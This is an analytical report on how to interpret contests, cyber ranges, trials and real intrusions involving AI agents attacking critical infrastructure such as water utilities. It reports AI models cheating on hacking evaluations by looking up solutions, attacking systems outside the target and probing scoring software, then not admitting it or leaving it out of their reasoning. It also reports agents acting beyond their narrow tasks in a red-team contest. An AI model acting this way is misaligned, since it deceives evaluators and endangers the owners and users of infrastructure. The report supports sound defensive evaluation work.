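Partial credit is most useful to an infrastructure owner when it shows where the runs stopped. Two agents may each complete four steps of seven, one stopping in the billing system and the other at the screen that controls the pumps. Their scores are the same, but the second result should worry the water company far more. If the referees record how many runs crossed from the office network into the plant, how many reached a controller and how many changed what the equipment did, the owner can calculate a success rate for each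 stage, although the rates for later stages will be based on fewer runs.

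## Reading the evidence from competitions and controlled trials

Much of the publicity about AI hackers comes from contests, which are scored differently from cyber range exercises. In a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), organisers hide short strings of text, called flags, in files or deliberately vulnerable systems. Teams submit the flags they find for points, and the team with the most points wins, sometimes with ties broken by time.

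Competitions use points, times and ranks to sort the entrants. A team can win by solving many unrelated puzzles, while the owner of a waterworks may care about a single route to the pumps and whether anyone would notice an intruder on it. A rank also depends on who else entered.

### The Dragos industrial contest

Dragos, an industrial security company, runs the online contest closest to this subject. The 2025 edition lasted 48 hours, from 29 to 31 October. According to Dragos' *Another Record-Breaking Year*, nearly 2,000 players formed more than 1,200 teams and worked on 33 challenges, in which a fictional group of attackers moves from a phishing email to an industrial control system.

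Alias Robotics, whose models assisted defenders at Locked Shields, entered its agent, CAI. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025), the company's own account, reports that CAI led between the seventh and eighth hours and finished sixth, with 32 challenges solved and 18,900 points.

Dragos named only the top five teams, so its record is consistent with the sixth place but doesn't confirm it. The other details fit. The company counted 34 challenges and Dragos counted 33, probably because Dragos left out a 600-point puzzle that nobody solved. Without that puzzle the maximum score is 19,900, which matches the official winner's score of 19,899 after a one-point deduction for a hint.

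The 18,900 points are CAI's total before deductions for hints, and the company took every hint available. Neither the hints nor the decision to stop after 24 hours can have lowered the final score much, though the developers say both lowered it. The top three teams lost between 1 and 14 points each to hints. CAI solved its last challenge after about 20 hours. Only two were then left, and it had already failed at both, in one case with human help. Solving the one that other teams solved would have added 1,000 points and put CAI level with the leaders.

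The company also reports that CAI scored its first 10,000 points 37% faster than the average of the five best human teams. That average includes hxteam, which took more than 20 hours to reach 10,000 points and still came second. Without hxteam, CAI's advantage falls to about 18%. CAI reached 10,000 points ten minutes before its fastest rival. Dragos' published results don't show which teams used AI, so some of the "human" teams may have used it too.

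CAI had human help too. Alias Robotics' marketing page, *Dragos OT CTF 2025*, describes the agent as running in "fully automated mode" and puts the cost at €1.44. But the company's paper describes the run as "not fully autonomous", because people fetched the challenges, submitted the flags and gave the agent minimal hints. It isn't clear what the €1.44 covers, but it can't include those people's time.

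More than half of CAI's points came from examining previously collected evidence, such as captured network traffic, event logs and files from compromised computers. *DISC 2026*, Dragos' conference FAQ, describes the contest as a set of "defensive and forensic challenges". CAI's result is therefore better evidence of how well an agent could assist a blue team, or a red team studying a plant's traffic, than of how well it could attack a running plant.

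No results from a 2026 edition of the contest appear to be public, and that year's conference page still gave the 2025 contest dates. SUTD published results from another industrial contest, CISS 2025 in Singapore, but they list the ten best red teams without identifying any as AI.

### Contests between AI and people

General hacking contests have had more AI entrants, and the agents' results vary widely. In March 2025, Palisade Research and the training company Hack The Box set seven AI agents against human teams on 20 puzzles, mostly about breaking codes and working out what a program does. Four of the agents solved 19 puzzles, according to *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026). The best agent, CAI again, came 20th, which put it in the top 5% of the 403 teams that registered and the top 13% of the 158 that solved at least one puzzle.

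The same agents then did much worse in a larger and more varied Hack The Box contest, Cyber Apocalypse 2025. CAI solved 20 of 62 challenges and came 859th, and the other agents solved between two and five. Anthropic's Claude also had uneven results, solving 19 of 20 puzzles in one 2025 contest and none at PlaidCTF. The same agent can therefore look very strong or very weak depending on which contest is quoted.

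The gap may exist partly because older puzzles have published solutions. Shapira describes a study, CTFusion, in which agents solved 14.4% of the challenges in a public collection but only 6.3% of new ones in live contests. When the researchers gave one agent web search, they found 63 cases in which it had copied a flag. An exercise organiser who reuses a published scenario could have the same problem.

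Since then, AI and human teams have become harder to separate, because strong human teams have adopted agents. In November 2025, Hack The Box compared 120 teams with AI and 958 without on the same 36 challenges. Overall, the teams with AI had 3.2 times the solve rate, but among the top 5% the ratio was only 1.7. The fastest AI-assisted teams worked three to four times faster than human-only teams, but the only team to finish all 36 challenges was human, and the best AI team finished 32 (Pogorelec, 2026, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*).

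Those ratios don't measure what AI adds, because the teams chose whether to use it. In the 2026 edition of another Hack The Box contest, 17 of the top 25 teams had registered an AI agent, compared with 16 of the next 75 and 21 of all the teams below them. Agents may have helped those teams reach the top, or good teams may have been quicker to adopt them. Hack The Box doesn't claim to know which. AI may also slow some teams down. According to Shapira, some weaker teams with AI were 12.5% slower in the November 2025 contest, and such teams can lose time following an agent that isn't making progress.

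The 2026 wins also need context. Veria Labs reported that its agent system solved all 52 challenges at BSidesSF, a security conference in San Francisco. The official standings ranked its team first of 688, but 16 teams had the same maximum score. In August, a team from the car security company AUTOCRYPT won the Car Hacking Village contest at DEF CON, a large annual hacking conference in Las Vegas. ThreatCluster's *AUTOCRYPT Secures First Place at DEF CON 34 Automotive Hacking Competition* (2026), based on a company press release, reports that the team used several AI agents and finished every challenge in half of the 50 hours allowed, against 83 teams. AUTOCRYPT had come third the year before, so its staff were already skilled, and one contest can't show how much the agents added. The result is a little more relevant to a plant than code-breaking puzzles are, because cars contain physical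 controllers.

Some organisers have kept AI out of their contests. The 2026 final of LakeCTF, a contest at the Swiss university EPFL (2026), allowed no language models, so there is little to learn from comparing a human team's rank there with an AI-assisted team's rank at BSidesSF.

### A contest with live defenders

The contest most like an infrastructure exercise is the American National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which students defend a network against professional red-teamers. In April 2026, ten student teams took part, and Anthropic arranged another defending team made up entirely of AI agents. Some of the seven red-teamers also used agents (*AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown*, The Star, 2026, reprinted from The New York Times).

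The agents were useful but erratic. Dan Borges, a security engineer on the red team, used them to do repetitive work on many machines while he planned the next stage. One agent then installed malware, apparently to study it, on Borges' own laptop. While another red-teamer, David Cowen, was getting lunch, an agent broke into a machine and shared its access with the other agents. Cowen and a colleague otherwise kept their agents on narrow tasks and watched for serious mistakes.

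The AI blue team used up to 32 agents and finished seventh of 11 against student teams of eight. This suggests it was probably no better than a good student team, but Cowen and his colleague, who relied heavily on Claude, attacked the AI team while the other red-teamers attacked the students. The AI team's attackers may have been easier or harder to stop, so its rank may overstate or understate its ability.

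The attackers' side is more interesting to an exercise owner because the agents worked against people who were trying to stop them, which happens in few other contests. But there is no count of what the agents did without help, and the red-teamers were veterans.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge tested whether software could find and repair flaws in other software without human help. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the health research agency. The targets were open-source programs written in C and Java, of the kind that infrastructure and hospitals depend on. Each team built a system that had to find a flaw, prove that it was real and write a working patch. Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that came second, reports that the rules rewarded speed and accuracy and prohibited human interaction during the contest.

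Seven systems reached the final in August 2025 and searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted flaws. Together, they found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA reports these results as 86% and 68%, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier, but its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives 77% and 61%. The presentation's percentages are based on 70 planted flaws, while the higher ones work out only if the total is 63. DARPA also describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that teams identified, but 43 of 54 would be 80%. Quoting the counts avoids these inconsistencies.

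The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Six were in C programs and 12 in Java, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, and the maintainers of one C program found and fixed the same flaw in parallel. The teams patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws. This matters for infrastructure because much of the software inside industrial controllers and medical devices is written in C.

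The most frequently repeated figure is $152, but people describe it in different ways. In DARPA's slides it is the average cost of one successful task, which could be a proof that a flaw exists, a patch, a report or a bundle of these. The ACTION Institute, whose researchers helped to build one of the finalists, describes it as the cost of identifying and patching a vulnerability. All seven teams together spent about $359,000 on computing and model use and patched 54 different flaws, including the real ones, or roughly $6,600 per flaw. That is too high an estimate for an owner who runs only one system, because the seven systems were often looking for the same flaws, but $152 is probably too low. Neither figure includes the two years of engineering.

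All seven finalists agreed to publish their systems as open-source software, and four did so on the day of the announcement, Cybersecurity Dive reported. DARPA officials expect the tools to change how programmers deal with bugs. *SoK* (2026), an academic study of the competition, credits the teams with technical advances but finds limitations that remain open research problems. Later use of the systems is less well documented, and there appears to be no public account of a water company or hospital using one in an attack exercise.

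Such an owner would also need the source code. The contest systems worked on programs whose code is public, whereas a utility usually buys its controllers from a manufacturer that doesn't release the code. Even with a good patch, a plant may have to wait for its next shutdown to install it. The average of 45 minutes to produce a patch therefore doesn't measure how long a plant remains exposed.

### What AI adds to a less skilled attacker

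A randomised trial assigns access to AI by chance, which avoids the problem of entrants choosing for themselves whether to use it. AISI commissioned one from the research organisation RAND, which ran it between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 participants below the level of expert hackers. Half had access to AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the rest worked without AI. Each participant tried cybersecurity challenges built around three complete attack chains of increasing difficulty.

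On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the early questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the AI gave people enough basic skill or motivation to get started and keep going.

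A result that is not statistically significant does not show that AI had no effect. Suppose each group had 40 novices, and 30% finished the chain without AI and 48% with it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3 to +39 points, so the data would be consistent with AI giving no help or a great deal. A trial would need about 110 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 18-point gain, which is more than the total number of participants in RAND's trial. That trial is too small to settle whether AI helps novices, and there were hardly any successes to compare on the harder chains.

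The speed results are even weaker. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison also loses some of the benefit of randomisation because it includes only people who finished. If AI helps weaker novices to finish, the finishers with AI will be less able on average than those without it, and the true gain in speed could be larger than measured.

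Refusals also held participants back. Half of those with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-up attempts. So the trial measured roughly what a beginner could get from ordinary filtered models in late 2025. An approved red team with relaxed filters would probably get more, and so would a criminal using an open model without filters.

The models have also improved since the trial. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that by December 2026 OpenAI's newest model had beaten the hardest range AISI had built. The trial's low completion rates on the harder chains are therefore a poor guide to what a novice could do today, particularly if the novice only supplies the target and lets an agent do the work. The trial's design is still useful because, if an exercise succeeds with an agent and a junior tester,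 only a comparison with similar testers working without the agent can show how much of the success came from the AI.

### What carries over to a national exercise

Entrants in a contest know that every puzzle has an answer. Dragos' staff checked before the start that every challenge was solvable, and teams lost nothing for wrong answers, so an agent could keep guessing until the website accepted a flag. On a real network there may be no way in, nobody confirms a correct guess, and each wrong one may trigger an alarm. Contests therefore make finding a weakness easier than it would be on a real network, and they barely test whether an agent can recognise that there isn't one.

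Most contest puzzles also don't react to the agent. Reading a file of captured traffic doesn't alert anyone, so the agent has no reason to be quiet. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues accept this limitation and add that real adversaries adapt and try to avoid detection. A blue team can't infer from CAI's speed at Dragos how long it would have to catch a similar agent, because CAI might have to slow down to stay hidden. The collegiate competition is better evidence on this point, though its defenders were students guarding an unfamiliar network rather than a utility's regular night staff.

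Contests also do not usually penalize damage. In DARPA's first all-machine hacking tournament, held in 2016, a team could lose points if its repair broke a program. Most capture-the-flag contests have no equivalent, so a reckless agent scores as well as a careful one. This is the most serious omission for anyone planning to connect an agent to working pumps, and a high contest rank does not make up for it.

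Contest rankings are also hard to interpret because entrants choose whether to compete. Dragos designs its contest for beginners as well as experts, so an agent that finishes ahead of 1,200 teams has beaten some people who were there to learn. The university study in which the agent ARTEMIS came second had only ten human testers, but they were paid professionals, so its ranking is more informative than most from contests.

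Much of the human help behind an AI entry comes before the contest starts. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* reports that the people behind entries in Palisade's contests had spent between 17 and 500 hours preparing them. This is fair, since human teams prepare too, but the results don't show how well the same model would perform for an owner who spends only an afternoon setting it up.

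Some of the skills carry over to real plants. CAI quickly made sense of industrial network traffic and unfamiliar files, work that plants have trouble hiring for, without separate training for each kind of challenge. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues present the result as an upper bound on the agent's ability because it had every hint, but the bound applies at most to that system in October 2025. A red team without an industrial specialist could reasonably use a newer agent to study recordings from the plant before an exercise, with an engineer checking its conclusions. The contest offers almost no evidence on whether to let the agent send commands to the plant.

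## Judging whether the simulated attack resembles a real one

A success count applies only to the simulation that produced it, however many runs it covers. Before spending money based on the result, an owner needs to know whether the target resembled the real plant, whether the agent resembled the attacker they fear, and whether success in the exercise predicts success in a real attack. An exercise can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, an accurate copy of a waterworks is of limited use if the agent attacks it more noisily than any real intruder would.

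### Whether the target resembles the plant

Most published AI scores come from networks that nobody was defending. On AISI's first two ranges, the agent also started inside the network and faced no penalty for setting off alerts. Even on Zero Energy, nobody responded to the alerts.

The best measurement of how defenders affect an attack comes from Alias Robotics, which sells AI security agents. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 an hour to attack a simulated network of 30 machines holding 30 flags. They then repeated the attack with AI defenders in different positions.

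| Defence | Flags the attacker took, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| One AI defender on a single machine | 18 to 21, depending on the machine |
| One AI defender on every machine | 0 |
| One AI defender in control of all machines | 0 |

A single badly placed defender made almost no difference, so "the range had defenders" is not enough information to interpret a score.

The two zeros are also less impressive than they look, because the defenders won by blocking so much traffic that every server became unreachable. A water company that did this would lose its billing and email, and perhaps the screens that show its tank levels, which is roughly what an attacker might have wanted. The researchers counted only flags, so the outage did not count against the defenders. At Locked Shields, by contrast, the teams had to keep an energy provider running. Leaving out defenders makes an attacker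 look stronger than it is, but including them has the opposite effect if they are allowed to switch everything off.

The layout of the network seems to matter even more. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, ran 20 attacks with Opus 4.6 against AI defenders, ten on each of two ranges. One range modelled a technology company with a fairly open network. The other modelled a healthcare provider and a government agency, with strict barriers between parts of the network. The attackers compromised two to 12 machines in every run on the first range. On the second, they compromised none in nine runs, and in the tenth they took two machines after the defender's session had ended.

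SANS draws a similar lesson from real industrial incidents, where intruders moved quickly through networks with weak internal barriers and were slower and easier to manage in well-divided ones. This agreement is reassuring because the evidence comes from real incidents rather than ranges. Still, comparing two ranges can't isolate the effect of layout, because they also differed in other ways. For instance, the company network's builders had deliberately left default passwords in place.

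The attackers also had limited time, about five and a half hours per run. In earlier work on the same healthcare and government range, an AI attacker with no opponent needed about 48 hours in total to compromise it. Balassone and colleagues argue that longer runs would have changed nothing, because the agents had started to repeat themselves. They may be right, but a real intruder can return a week later, and the ten results show only that the network held for about five and a half hours.

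A fair penalty for setting off an alert has to depend on how the defenders respond, because an alert matters only if somebody acts on it effectively. Ending the run as soon as the agent sets off an alert, an obvious way to make a range more realistic, would sometimes give the wrong result. The fastest detection in the 20 runs took eight minutes, and the attacker in that run still went on to take over every machine on the network, including the defender's own. In three of the ten company runs, the defender never noticed the attacker at all.

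The lack of a penalty can also hide what an agent is capable of, because the agent has no reason to be quiet, as in most contests. Some of the agents on the second range made more than 50,000 password guesses, which any competent security team would notice. Such a run doesn't show whether the same agent could have worked slowly and stayed hidden if its instructions had rewarded that.

Real defences also change over time. Prinos and Brush (2026) point out in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* that the leading commercial products for protecting individual computers now contain AI components that act on their own, where operators used to set the rules. If an agent scores lower in June than in March, the cause may be a change in how such a product behaves rather than a change in the agent. An owner who compares runs before and after a repair has to allow for this.

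The attacker's starting access also affects the score. In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), Booz Allen tested 18 models on a defended company network, once with a stolen employee log-in and once without. Four models gained full administrative control of the network with the log-in, but only Anthropic's Claude Mythos did so without it. An owner with good outer defences should therefore give less weight to a score from an exercise that grants access at the start.

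How much to discount the results of an exercise that grants access depends on who will use them. Suppose an agent gets into one utility in five from outside, and takes control in 30% of the networks it enters. Any one utility then has a 6% chance of losing control in a single attempt, much less than the 30% that an exercise with granted access would measure, and a water company can reasonably care about the 6%. But an attacker who tries 100 such utilities will almost certainly succeed somewhere (1 − 0.94^100 is above 99%), so a government that commissions a national exercise should care about that higher figure.

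Starting in the office network can also make the plant look safer than it is. If a contractor has left a pump controller connected to the internet, an intruder can skip the office network. Tests that make the agent cross the office network first will miss this route. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) describes a related problem with the tests researchers use to compare agents, most of which have small networks and fixed attack paths. Success on such a test shows that the agent can follow the path the test's builders laid out, but the real plant may have others.

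### Whether the agent resembles the attacker

Balassone and colleagues also tested whether an agent can imitate a particular group. They configured Opus 4.6 as five state-backed groups, three Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean, using the descriptions in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. They checked what share of the techniques each agent used on the company network appears in the group's official record. The share ranged from 55% for the North Korean group Lazarus to 80% for APT29, which belongs to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

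Those percentages can overstate the resemblance because they cover only the techniques an agent used, not the ones it left out. An agent that used five very common techniques could score 100%. The agents used only 4% to 34% of the techniques that were both in their group's record and possible on the ranges. All five simulated groups opened their attacks in the same way because the same model played them with the same tools. None of them got in by phishing, wrote custom malware, disguised its communications or covered its tracks. APT29 is known for staying hidden for long periods, so an imitation that makes no effort to hide lacks the feature that makes the group dangerous.

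For an infrastructure owner, the most important gap is that the ranges contained no industrial equipment. One of the five groups, Sandworm, is known for attacks on industrial systems, but the agent playing it had no chance to attempt one, though that is what a power company most fears from the group. An owner shouldn't describe a test like this as showing how the company would fare against Sandworm.

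Other owners care less about a named group than about how capable an AI attacker can be, and Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index tries to measure that. The index is the average of two scores. One measures how well a model finds flaws in compiled software without seeing the source code. The other measures how far it gets in an intrusion, from first scanning the network to full administrative control. The firm took the intrusion score from network and security logs and not from what the models claimed. These are some of the results from the first edition:

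| Model (rank) | Finding flaws | Intrusion | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos (1) | 74 | 86 | 80 |
| Grok-4.5 (2) | 43 | 55 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (3) | 39 | 53 | 46 |
| GLM-5.2 (6) | 27 | 47 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (15) | 0 | 27 | 13 |
| Qwen3-Coder (18) | 0 | 9 | 4 |

Each model issued commands one at a time, without the usual scaffold, so the test measured the model alone. Booz Allen then gave Claude Sonnet 5, which had ranked 15th, a scaffold built for attacks and reported that it rivalled Mythos. The Next Web credited the scaffold with closing a 67-point gap.

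That probably goes a little too far. Booz Allen published no score for the combination, and its description suggests that the scaffold helped with the intrusion. If Sonnet's intrusion score rose to Mythos' 86 and its score for finding flaws stayed at zero, its index would be 43, which would put it fourth. Even so, the ranking of intrusion skill is a nearly worthless guide to what an attacker could do with a given model, because real attackers use tools. Booz Allen also hasn't tested Chinese or openly available models with good scaffolds, and those models are the easiest for criminals to get.

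The test of finding flaws had two parts. The easier part used a small program with a planted flaw, and American, Chinese, open and closed models all scored close to the maximum. The harder part used a large piece of production software with a real, unpublished flaw. Nine leading models all scored zero, including one that examined the right component and concluded that it was safe.

Booz Allen's account isn't fully consistent. Booz Allen also says that Anthropic's best models did identify the genuine flaw and that Mythos could exploit it. The Next Web suggests that the zero reflects how the test was scored rather than the result of every attempt. Or Mythos may not have been among the nine, which would fit its high score for finding flaws. If the planted flaw was easy for every model to find, it is also odd that eight of the 18 models have a total of zero for finding flaws, unless some of them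 never took that test.

A single genuine flaw is a small sample, and another one might have been easier. The planted flaw is the more useful warning for exercise organisers. If nearly every model finds it, it can't distinguish a dangerous attacker from a mediocre one. A range full of planted flaws shows whether an agent can exploit weaknesses that somebody intended to be found. That is a realistic test for a utility that still has default passwords on its equipment, but it is much less informative for a well-maintained plant, where an intruder might need to find something new.

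Models can find real flaws under better conditions. Teams from nine British government organisations spent a month using leading models to search their own public code, and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings for £13,000 in model use. Some were critical, but safeguards elsewhere already made others harmless. The teams had the source code, which most intruders facing a pump controller don't. They also split the work into stages and had experts check the results. The centre warns that a model with a high benchmark score won't necessarily find real vulnerabilities, and it concludes that the choice of model matters less than how people use it. This conclusion, from a body that isn't selling anything, supports Booz Allen's finding about scaffolds.

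The index also goes out of date quickly. In the first edition, one model could complete the whole intrusion by itself. When Booz Allen updated the index on 28 October 2026, three of the 30 models it covered could do so. Claude Opus 5 took control of the network in every attempt, with and without the stolen log-in. The best intrusion score for a Chinese model had risen from 47 to 70.

Some of the scores partly measure willingness to attack, since Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused where Booz Allen lacked special access to them. GLM-5.3-Flash, the Chinese model that scored 70, runs on the user's own computer, so no provider can refuse requests or monitor its use. For an owner worried about criminals, an agent built on a model like that, with a good scaffold, is probably a closer match to the real attacker than the top-ranked model used through its provider.

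### What a result reached by a shortcut is worth

An agent can also reach its goal in a way that has little to do with the plant. AISI calls this cheating, which it defines as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the agent intends to deceive. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which broke the rules in some of their hacking tests without being prompted to. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 attempted a shortcut in 67 of its 475 runs, or 14.1%. The rate was 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

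The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target and probed the scoring software for the answer. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated. It used another model to look for cheating and expects that monitor to have missed some cases, so the true rates are probably higher. At the published rates of 7.8% to 14.1% per run, an exercise of ten runs has a 56% to 78% chance of including at least one attempt to cheat (1 − 0.922^10 and 1 − 0.859^10). Many of these attempts will have failed, but the rates are high enough that readers should ask whether a person read the transcripts before accepting a count of successes.

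Looking up published solutions can raise an agent's score substantially. In one experiment by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, an agent captured 19 of 27 flags on a commercial training network, but the researchers then found that it had looked up published solutions. They threw out the run and could verify only 14 of the flags, which lowered the success rate from 70% to 52%.

The value of a shortcut depends on whether it exists at the real plant. If the agent found the answer online or in the scoring software, the run provides no evidence about the plant. Referees shouldn't count it as a success for the agent or for the defences, which the agent may have stopped attacking once it had the answer. It makes sense to repeat the run. If the agent escaped into the software that hosts the simulation, it has found a weakness in the range, which the range's owner should fix.

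An agent can break the rules of an exercise and still behave like a real attacker. An agent that leaves its scope to attack a contractor's gateway has cheated by AISI's definition, and referees should stop it. But a criminal wouldn't respect the scope either, and the gateway may be the most likely way into the plant. The report should therefore mark the run as invalid but also describe the route, which the owner should investigate with the contractor's agreement.

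Shortcuts are hard to detect afterwards. When AISI asked the models what they had done, they didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left it out too. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action in 87% of its cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the violation in 40% of its cases. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a result, and as far as it knows, none of its published scores depends on a shortcut. However, cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent group that tests AI models.

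If nobody resets the range between runs, scores can be inflated without any cheating. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) saw one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same system. A second success in those conditions isn't independent of the first.

### How real intrusions compare

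The best-documented real case involving a water utility is from Monterrey, Mexico. An unknown intruder broke into several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. The security company Gambit Security recovered much of the intruder's material and asked Dragos to examine the part about a municipal water and drainage utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* explains that the intruder used Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's models to analyse the stolen data.

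The intruder had shown no interest in industrial equipment. But within hours of gaining access to the office network, Claude identified a server linking the network to the plant's systems, recognised why it mattered and tried to get in. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder had reached the plant. Dragos sells monitoring and uses the case to argue for more of it. But it mainly concludes that it has not seen AI agents disrupt infrastructure by themselves, and it thinks current models add speed rather than new industrial techniques.

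Six months later, the American agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA described a very different kind of attack in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). Unidentified attackers were looking for Siemens controllers left exposed to the internet. They used AI to write scripts that could read and change data on the controllers, and disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The agencies believe the attackers were probably gathering information and testing their methods in preparation for later disruption. The advisory doesn't describe any disruption they had already caused. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*, quotes Brian Proctor, chief executive of the security company Frenos, calling this "the first half of an effects operation".

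The table compares these cases with the exercises that have used AI attackers.

| Step | Monterrey | Siemens controllers | Exercises with AI attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a victim | Claude noticed the plant by chance | Searched the internet for exposed devices | The organisers choose |
| Getting in | The intruder entered the office network | Went directly to the controllers | Organisers often grant access |
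| Crossing the office network | Claude did most of the work | Not needed | Covered in detail |
| Reaching the plant | Tried and failed | Reached some exposed controllers | Some ranges and laboratories |
| Changing the process | No evidence | Changed stored data, perhaps as a test | A few laboratory trials |
| Staying unnoticed for weeks | Part of a campaign of about two months | Disguised the tools | Almost absent |

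The exercises are most realistic about the middle of an attack, when an agent on a range works through an office network with well-known techniques and looks for a way to the machinery. Claude did much the same in Monterrey. The ranges don't test the start of an attack, when the attacker picks one badly protected plant from thousands, although the Siemens campaign depended on that step. They also rarely test what happens afterwards, over weeks.

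The human role also differs. In Monterrey a person directed the AI, whereas ranges usually measure an agent working alone. An exercise in which an agent gets stuck may therefore understate the danger from the same agent when a mediocre hacker can help it continue. Exercises can also overstate the danger, because a real attacker with an AI model may not do as well as a research team with a carefully built scaffold. In spring 2026 researchers found ZionSiphon, malware meant to disrupt Israeli desalination plants. Dragos' *ZionSiphon* describes it as a poor attempt to produce such malware with a language model and reports that its broken code would not have caused significant harm.

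There is too little evidence to say how well exercise scores predict real results. The timing of the Monterrey intrusion fits the results from simulated ranges. Early in 2026 no model could finish AISI's simulated industrial attack, and the AI in Monterrey failed at the edge of the plant. But one intrusion can't confirm that exercises predict real attacks, and the attempt might have worked against a utility with a weaker password. More recent evidence about ordinary networks is stronger, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's live systems in July 2026, but there is no comparable evidence for a working plant.

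### Do exercises overstate or understate the danger?

Exercises may overstate the danger because the ranges leave out people who respond to alerts, the need to get in from outside, and flaws that nobody planted. AISI has said it can't be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI repeated in its later assessment that its evidence doesn't show how models would perform against defended company networks. Booz Allen reports that tactics such as feeding false information to AI attackers cut their success by more than 95%. If that is right, scores from undefended ranges could greatly overstate how well AI attackers would do against defended systems. But the firm launched a product for disrupting such attacks alongside the index, and The Next Web notes that nobody has independently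 verified the figure.

Tests may instead hold the attacker back. Token budgets stop runs that were still making progress, and simple scaffolds leave much of a model's ability unused, as happened with Sonnet 5. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's view that its tests may slightly underestimate open models, because nobody had tuned the models for the task.

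RAND's trial, in which almost nobody finished the harder challenges, is the clearest example of an underestimate. Sperisen and colleagues later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The instructions contained no real hacking knowledge, and people intervened only when a process got stuck.

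Both arguments are correct, but the missing defences are mainly a reason to doubt successes, while the small budgets and simple scaffolds are mainly a reason to doubt failures. An owner whose exercise ended in a successful attack should ask which of the missing defences their plant has. A small utility with one IT person and nobody watching overnight is much like an undefended range, so the attack would probably also succeed on its office network. A large grid operator with a well-divided network and staff on duty at all hours can give the same result much less weight.

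A failed attack deserves more suspicion at either company, because the next model or a better scaffold may succeed where this one didn't. Physical damage is the exception, because so few exercises have included the final step from controlling a device to harming the process that both their successes and their failures are weak evidence about it. The real intrusions described here also stopped short of that step.

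## Turning the findings into repairs

Once an owner has decided how far to trust a result, somebody has to change the plant or the way its staff work. The best public model for this comes from two red-team assessments, run by human testers, that CISA described in August 2026. CISA carried them out at the same time at a water utility and an organisation in the government services sector, both of which had asked to be tested.

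### How far CISA's testers got

In their headlines, Starks reported that the water sector had passed, while Paganini reported that the testers had fully compromised both organisations. CISA's own words, which both articles quote, support both accounts because each describes a different stage of the test.

At the utility, three employees clicked malicious links, and each time the security software raised a medium-severity alert. According to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), staff isolated the computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes, which ended the testers' access. CISA then switched to an "assume breach" test, in which the utility gave the testers a computer inside the network with the access they would have had if nobody had noticed them.

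From there the testers took control of the log-in management system and reached sensitive business systems and every employee's email. They also reached a computer in the buffer network between the office and the plant, but the defenders spotted them again and cut that computer off. *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), from WaterISAC, the water sector's body for sharing security information, describes this as a blocked attempt to reach the control network. The testers took over the office network, but only after the utility had let them in, and they didn't get into the plant.

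At the government organisation they did not need this help. They compromised four workstations, took over the log-in system and reached every business system they had targeted. They also read the security staff's email to find out whether anyone had noticed, and nobody had.

The utility's second stage is worth taking seriously, even if it seems artificial. The staff caught all three intrusions, but a team that caught only 29% of such intrusions would still catch three out of three 2.4% of the time (0.29^3). Three catches are therefore weak evidence about how the staff would handle the next hundred emails a criminal could send.

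### What made the report usable

After the utility isolated the three computers, CISA continued the exercise from inside the network. This gave the staff a list of weaknesses to repair, including passwords stored in plain text and accounts without a second log-in check. If CISA had stopped there, the utility would have had a good result but kept these weaknesses.

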